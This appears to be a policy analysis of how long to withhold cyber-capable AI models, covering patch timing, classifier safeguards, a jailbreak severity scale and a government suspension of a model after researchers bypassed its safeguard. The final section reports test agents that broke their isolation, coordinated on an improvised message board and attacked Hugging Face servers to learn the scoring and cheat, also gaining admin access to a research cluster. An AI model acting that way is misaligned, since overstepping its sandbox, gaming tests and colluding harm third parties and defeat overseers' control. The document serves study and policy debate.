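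ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the lag between public releases of American and Chinese models understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months to the lag to account for this.

It also argues that holding a model back can delay rivals. Chinese companies learn from American models by collecting their answers, buying the same training data later at lower prices, and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. If American companies held each model for six more months, Chinese companies would start learning from it six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

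Holding a model back may slow imitators, which is a good answer to the claim that every delay hands the lead to China. The point is less useful for deciding how long to hold a particular model. OpenAI had a comparable model in the same month as Anthropic, far too soon to have copied one that the public could not use. A planner can reasonably hope for this effect, but should not add months to the schedule because of it.

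### When defenders will have patched

The company withholding the model does very little of the patching, which is mostly left to maintainers and the owners of affected machines. Project Glasswing showed how far behind maintainers can fall.

To illustrate what this means for a hold, using invented rates, suppose that owners patch half of the affected systems in the first 60 days after defenders get the model, half of the remainder in the next 60 days, and so on. The share patched by day *t* is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/60). The last column of the table uses a slower rate, at which owners take 180 days to patch half of the remaining systems.

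| Days since defenders got the model | Patched, if half takes 60 days | Patched, if half takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 11% |
| 90 | 65% | 29% |
| 145 (from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights) | 81% | 43% |
| 195 (the middle of Epoch AI's range) | 89% | 53% |

At the faster rate, a 30-day head start leaves 71 per cent of systems exposed when everyone gets the model, and the full 195 days leaves 11 per cent. Each extra month achieves less than the one before. The first 30 days reduce the share of systems exposed by 29 percentage points, while the 30 days after day 180 reduce it by fewer than four. A decision-maker who knew the real rate could compare each month's gain with the harm to defenders outside the trusted group.

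The illustration is probably too hopeful. It assumes that patching starts at once and that every system eventually gets a patch. If a fifth of the machines can never receive one, the patched share stops at 80 per cent however long the hold lasts. Z.ai's programme also shows that repairs can lag far behind discovery. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its scans had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest, but it planned to publish the weights roughly two weeks later.

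A fix can also endanger users before they can install it, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they release the update. Epoch AI's Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One attack could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious web page. Updating promptly would not have protected users, because the update did not yet exist. A head start therefore helps most when maintainers can find a flaw, fix it and ship the update before attackers have a model like GLM-5.3.

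All of this assumes that the supply of serious flaws runs down as people fix them, which security experts have long disagreed about. MTS argues that it does, because Mythos Preview found one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD rather than a thousand. This is weak evidence, since a stronger model might find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. The newsletter suggests a better test, which is to see what the next generation of models finds in code that defenders have already cleaned up with AI. If each new generation finds another large batch of flaws, holding a model back protects people only until the next one arrives, however well defenders patch.

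### Whether a government knows more

A government has some information that a single laboratory lacks. It may see unreleased models from several companies, and its intelligence agencies may know something about foreign ones. It can also order its own departments to patch by a certain day and check whether they did. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary clearinghouse, through which three federal agencies and industry would coordinate scans, confirm flaws and distribute patches. If companies take part, officials could know more than anyone else about how repairs are progressing.

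The public record gives less reason to think that officials can foresee new abilities. AISI, a government body, has access to models before their release, yet two models overtook its February estimate within about two months. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has published assessments of Z.ai's models only after release. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, released in June, cites figures from 17 July, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, more than two weeks after the weights were released.

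Nobody outside government can check classified forecasts, though they may be better. An official who wants a longer hold could still publish the share of federal systems that remain unpatched. That figure would not help an attacker much, and it would be a stronger reason for the hold than an unexplained warning about what the next model might do.

### How long the holds have been

None of the 2026 holds comes with a published calculation of its length. The numbers in the executive order came from bargaining. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30 days.

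The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, such as power companies and banks. Unless the government shares what it finds, those partners cannot start looking for flaws until the period ends. If a rival catches up 145 days after the government got the model, then at the 60-day rate in the illustration, the partners would have patched 74 per cent of their systems by that point, compared with 81 per cent if they had not had to wait.

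Mythos Preview was held back the longest. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead by doing so. Vetted defenders had the model for only the last nine weeks. Z.ai delayed its open weights by only two weeks, to run further tests and strengthen safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Fasano and colleagues later got past Z.ai's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks, so the delay seems to have achieved little.

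Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three measures on 30 November that restrict different things.

| Measure | Length | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | The first stage of training Anthropic's next model |
| Internal wait | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make later models more capable |
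| Release pause | No fixed date | General release of new frontier models |

Only the release pause gives defenders time before the public gets a model. Scripps News reports that during the training delay, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up computers that better protect its model weights from theft. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei also wants a law setting the internal wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

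Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how these measures affect when dangerous abilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones these abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

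The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. If it stayed in force while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate similar delays to superintelligence, including 37 days from a 14-day wait. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm these estimates.

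Even with the estimate of 2 to 3 days, the training delay could be useful, because six weeks of extra security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if the next dangerous ability arrives almost on schedule. But the estimate means that nobody should count the six weeks as extra time for hospitals or banks to patch.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, since they never saw the original schedule and will not see training start. The post adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month. The release pause is easier to observe but has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides when its protections are good enough to end it.

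### Why short holds that someone must renew work better

Suppose a rival is equally likely to match a model after 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. On average, a fixed 12-month hold would continue for 4.5 months after attackers had an equivalent, and a fixed 3-month hold would end 4.5 months before they did. If officials instead renewed a 30-day hold until they noticed a match, it would end within a month of the match in every case, and they wouldn't have to predict the date.

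A comparable model is easy to notice if a rival publishes its weights, but a foreign government may keep its model secret. Each decision to extend the hold should therefore also depend on repairs. If defenders patched many systems in the past month and expect to patch many more in the next, another 30 days is worthwhile. If patching has stopped because volunteer maintainers are overwhelmed, a longer hold will not help, but giving them money or staff might.

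Preparation depends even less on timing. A hospital that separates its medical devices from its office network is safer whenever the next dangerous model arrives, whether it comes from Anthropic or Z.ai, while a hold helps only if it covers the right months. When the dates are this uncertain, money and effort should go first to measures that work on any date, with holds used to allow time to put those measures in place.

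Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has doubted that even the hold on Mythos Preview was necessary. He argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3 came out. After a wave of critical flaws in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. His original argument also leaves out the head start that defenders got from the hold. They had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 appeared, which a leak in April would have prevented.

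The strongest objection to short holds is that a late response may not undo the harm. If officials let a hold lapse and then discover that they were wrong, they cannot recover stolen records or reverse a long power cut. Models will also keep improving while officials respond. If a new restriction takes three months to impose, the time horizon of the best models will have grown by 56 per cent at AISI's February rate and by 78 per cent at METR's. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver cannot see the edge, so slowing down a little is not enough and they should stop.

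Häggström writes about the development of superintelligence, where a single mistake might be the last. Lifland likewise wants a pause in AI research and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Their argument supports stopping the training of more powerful models, which a hold on release does not do. With cyberattacks, waiting also harms people. The risk of acting too late is a good reason to begin a hold before the evidence is complete and to require a decision before the hold lapses, but it does not justify a hold with no review date.

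The reply is a stronger argument against publishing weights than against hosting a model, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Anyone who wants to hold back a hosted model for another 30 days after the first hold should have to show what the extra time would achieve. With open weights, it is reasonable to keep renewing the hold until the developer shows that defenders have patched the flaws its model finds, or that an equally capable model is already available to download.

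## Judging safeguards, with the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company can release a model to the public before defenders finish patching if it can keep attackers from using the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order took the model offline because researchers had bypassed one of its safeguards. The dispute that followed was largely about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

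### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Mythos 5, which is restricted to vetted users, answers questions about hacking. When a user asks Fable 5 such a question, a classifier stops the model, the user sees a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. With its safeguards working, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker who failed to get past Fable 5's safeguards therefore gained very little over using Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

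Handing requests to Opus 4.8 also makes mistakes less serious, because a harmless user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Many users still complained. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi replies that these users were never going to get Mythos 5, and that without the safeguards Anthropic would not have released Fable 5, so Opus 4.8 would have answered all their questions instead of about 5 per cent.

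### How the layers work together

Anthropic backs up the classifiers with refusal training, access controls and reviews of past traffic for signs of misuse. To make these reviews possible, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

A classifier needs the other layers because an attacker can keep rewording a blocked request. Suppose the classifier misses 1 per cent of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63 per cent. If monitoring closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is just under 10 per cent. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and money. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

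Wording that gets past a safeguard once will often work again, so real attempts are not independent, and a jailbreak is worse than an occasional miss. An attack takes many kinds of request, so a narrow jailbreak still leaves the attacker stuck at the next step, while a universal jailbreak works for all those kinds.

In a bug bounty before the release, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another partner tried single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, which Anthropic disclosed at launch.

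The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Fable 5's 1,000 hours looks far better, but hours are a poor way to compare models when the testers differ in skill and are looking for different things.

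### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
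| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

A classifier's safety margin is the set of requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, someone who slightly tricks the classifier gets only an answer that was probably safe anyway. They would have to trick it much more thoroughly to get anything dangerous.

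The boundary between the two middle groups changes with what other companies sell. Later in the year Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted. A company can also narrow the margin once it has seen how people use the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change after which the biology classifier blocked far fewer harmless questions.

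### What the error rates mean

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users send a million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Ten harmful requests pass, and only about 2 per cent of the blocked requests are harmful (990 of 50,940). The share is this low because harmful requests are so rare that wrongly blocking even a small share of the harmless ones far outnumbers the correct blocks. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, about 69 per cent of the requests blocked by the same classifier would be harmful.

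A single blocked request is therefore weak evidence that someone is an attacker, and a company that closed accounts after one block would mostly lose honest customers. Repeated blocks are better evidence, although a security engineer may trigger many in a normal day's work.

The company could make the classifier stricter. Suppose it then catches 99.9 per cent of harmful requests but flags 15 per cent of harmless ones. One harmful request passes instead of ten, and the classifier blocks 99,900 more harmless requests, or 11,100 for each extra harmful request stopped. This may be worthwhile if one of those nine harmful requests would have led to an attack on a power company. If all nine sought help that Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, the company has annoyed its customers without preventing any harm.

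Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it is not a false-alarm rate. A company cannot count the harmful requests it failed to notice, so it has to estimate the share that get through from tests in which it knows which requests are harmful.

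### Grading a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks will succeed against any classifier, so companies and governments need a way to tell a minor one from an emergency. They had no agreed way to do this in June. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

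Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
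- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential can score 0.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is easy to find and use.

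Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have been serious then, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. The scale thus applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak.

The choice of comparison is therefore very important, and the draft lets the developer make it. Over time, each company's release also raises the baseline for all the others, so a jailbreak that would have been alarming in April can score zero by December even though it is just as useful to a criminal. A government concerned about total harm might reasonably want to track more than the gain over last month's models.

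### The suspension, from 9 June to 1 July

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

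After the release on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. According to two sources familiar with Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

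Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Officials say they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

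The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm and, according to the company, gave no specific details of the security concern. Its ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had switched the models off for everyone. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei rang the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, when he realised what the order meant, and that Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

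Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave Amazon's task to other models. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Outside experts came to a similar view. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. She thought it described ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that she and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter saying that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

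Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 hands over more ordinary coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders, according to a Fortune article on her review (Kahn, 2026). The 99 per cent figure suggests she was wrong about the fix, at least for this one technique, but she was right that it would make the model less useful to defenders.

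On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials worried more about who was using the model than about the model itself. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk of the models reaching people who should not have them. Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded the government (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

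### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass give a user? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive help that weaker models also give |
| What did officials say before the release? | That it would be the first test of the June executive order | That Anthropic could go ahead |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei called the problem minor and would not fix it | No, and it had no details at first |
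| Had a group linked to China gained access? | Officials suspected so | Officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak |

The first two claims on the government's side come from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and the other two come from Albergotti's (2026) *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is the named source for the claim about a refusal, but most of the rest comes from anonymous officials. Anthropic published its findings about the bypass under its own name, but its claims about the calls also come mainly from anonymous sources.

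The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is especially unclear. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first round of changes not good enough. Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still leave one known gap open. CAISI's own report would help settle this, but the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the June executive order.

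### The case for the order

On the afternoon of 12 June, officials had reasons to doubt that Anthropic was in control of its models. At least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. Anthropic had also given access to a company that worried the intelligence agencies, and there was the suspicion about China. The warning about Fable 5 came from an investor that had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Nobody in government yet knew the extent of the bypass, and anyone could sign up to use Fable 5.

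Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, unlike a successful attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day offline loses 1 unit of benefit from use, and each day with a serious jailbreak open causes 100 units of harm. Switching the model off is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 1 per cent. An official who had Amazon's report and no other tests could reasonably have put the chance at 5 per cent, in which case a day offline would avoid 5 units of expected harm and lose 1 unit of benefit.

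The same calculation counts against keeping the model offline for 18 days. If comparisons with other models lower the estimated chance to 0.5 per cent, another day offline prevents half a unit of harm but causes a full unit. Much of the evidence from those comparisons was available by 15 June, when the open letter came out. The government may have had classified reasons to put the chance higher, but any such reasons have not become public.

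Officials also had the milder option of asking Anthropic to widen Fable 5's classifier for a few days. The classifier already sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have sent almost every request involving software flaws there too. Most customers would have kept a working model, and the bypass would have given users nothing that Opus 4.8 didn't already provide. Both sides eventually settled on roughly this remedy. If Amodei refused any change, as Sacks says, officials had fewer choices, so it matters a lot whether Sacks is right.

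### The case against it

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave attackers nothing they did not already have. If so, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the CJS scale, even though it was easy to use. One party to the dispute drafted that scale afterward, so it is not a neutral standard. But it is sensible to test whether a bypass gives attackers new capabilities, and nobody has published evidence that this one did.

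Anthropic's evidence also has a gap. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's researchers used code whose flaws were already known. Weaker models' ability to find the same easy flaws shows that this demonstration was harmless, but not what the same technique would have done with code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post does not describe a test on harder code.

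Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, which supports this argument. Officials replied that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could expose only the abilities of GPT-5.5. This is a fair reason to hold a stronger model to a higher standard, but it applies here only if the bypass reached the stronger abilities.

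Anthropic brought some of this trouble on itself. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had said publicly since April that this class of model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so it had little reason to be surprised when officials took a report of a broken safeguard seriously.

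On the public evidence, the order does badly against the criteria that apply to any restriction. Mythos 5 could certainly attack real systems, but nobody has shown that Fable 5 with the bypass could do so any better than models already on sale. The order set no end date and left those other models available, including one that anybody could download. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, although their loss was limited because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good. A pause of a few days while CAISI tested the bypass would have been much easier to justify.

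### The allegation of a political motive

Some critics thought the order was a punishment. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of using fear to win favourable regulation.

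Officials' comments in June did not help. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that people in the administration who had wanted to give Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be the solution, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The administration also regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she was right about the code. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on AI exports, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and questioned whether security was the real reason.

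Sacks and the White House denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support their denial. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm, and the NSA had been worried before Amazon called. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after a technical change. That same month, it also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to limit GPT-5.6, although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

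Officials probably believed there was a security problem, but the hostility seems to have affected their response, because accounts from their own side give as much space to Anthropic's manner as to what the bypass could do. When an order comes without published reasons, there is no way to separate the security concern from the hostility, and even a well-founded decision will look like it was made out of resentment.

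### What would have justified the order

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It asked which tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would end the restriction. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy need not have prevented a reply.

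Good answers would have included most of the following.

1. A test in which the bypass led Fable 5 to find flaws, or build exploits, that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight models could not manage with the same code and the same number of attempts.
2. Evidence that the technique worked across many kinds of target, or got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack in a row.
3. Signs that someone had used it to do harm, or was about to.
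4. A record showing that officials had given Anthropic the details and proposed a narrower fix, and that the company had turned it down or the fix had failed.
5. A stated result that would bring the model back, such as a block rate against the technique that CAISI had confirmed.

The comparison with other models matters most, because the other considerations matter little without a gain in capability. Government testers with access to the models could probably have made the comparison over a weekend, since it needs only the bypass, several models and some code with hard-to-find flaws. If Fable 5 had found flaws the others missed, even a total shutdown would have been reasonable until the new classifier was ready.

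Investigators could also have checked for misuse. Fable 5 had been public for three days and Anthropic was keeping 30 days of traffic, so every request was still on file. A search for Amazon's technique could have shown whether anyone else was using it, and perhaps whether any of them had the links to China that officials suspected.

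## What a restriction on release does not reach

While Fable 5 was offline in June, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that had found the same flaws. A restriction on release prevents only harm that would have come from people using the released model. Attackers may instead use another company's model or get into the restricted one without permission. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, before anyone else has access.

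### Open-weight and foreign models

A company's classifiers do not cover downloaded copies of its model, and removing the model's own refusals takes only a little more work. Developers train a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few hacking tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals just by repeating the request a few times.

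In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht points out that the US government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic showed officials what its classifiers could do. The maker of an open-weight model cannot offer that assurance.

One country's restriction on release does not bind companies in another. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model in between. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. It completed "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The two governments could warn people about Kimi K3 but could not order Moonshot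 to wait. According to TechInformed, Moonshot went on to publish the weights under a licence that lets people modify the model.

The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, and with the leading American models, which the testers ran without safeguards.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits on ExploitBench's 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
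| Steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

A second outside test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but it had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model by early December. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, put it about three months behind the best closed models, but his estimate is of general ability and is weak evidence of its hacking ability.

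In a June WIRED article, *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Bruce Schneier argued that restricting Anthropic's models missed the point because smaller and cheaper open models could already match them with more sophisticated prompting, sometimes by working together. Kimi K3 did not complete a single exploit in the July tests, which is evidence against his claim for the hardest part of the work. But the testers gave it a standard set-up, and a determined attacker would try others.

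Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to expect such efforts to succeed. A weaker model can sometimes catch up by using more computing power on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Good supporting software also helps, and once someone has designed it, others can copy the design freely. Attackers may therefore close part of the gap without any new model coming out, and a test before release would not have measured that improvement.

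The case for delaying the strongest model anyway is that leading American models were, for a time, well ahead of any model available to download. In July, an attacker trying to turn a browser flaw into a full exploit would have got much further with one of them than with a downloadable model. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, which in this case lasted until the weights of GLM-5.3 became available.

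Small organisations with weak defences got much less protection from the delay. Kimi K3 could already attack networks like theirs, at least occasionally, once it had a foothold. Such attacks are also cheap to attempt. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude Opus models it also tested. Delaying the release of the best American model therefore mainly protects well-defended targets, which only the best models can attack.

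Leicht thinks a government could make a lockdown last, because advanced AI depends on chips and data centres that states can control, and a state with the best AI could use it to watch for rivals. A lockdown might work against future models, though it would greatly concentrate power. It would not recover the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Harm from models inside companies

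In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

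Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

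The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

No release rule would have covered the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that was never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had been limiting access to that model to selected partners at the government's request, and the evaluation began on 8 July, the day before the model's general launch. But this restriction applied only to people outside the company, so extending it would not have affected the copies OpenAI was testing.

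Those copies also ran with fewer safeguards than customers' copies do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. A model can therefore be more dangerous in the laboratory than in the product, and a release rule covers only the product. Releasing a model still carries risk, because the public includes people who want to cause harm.

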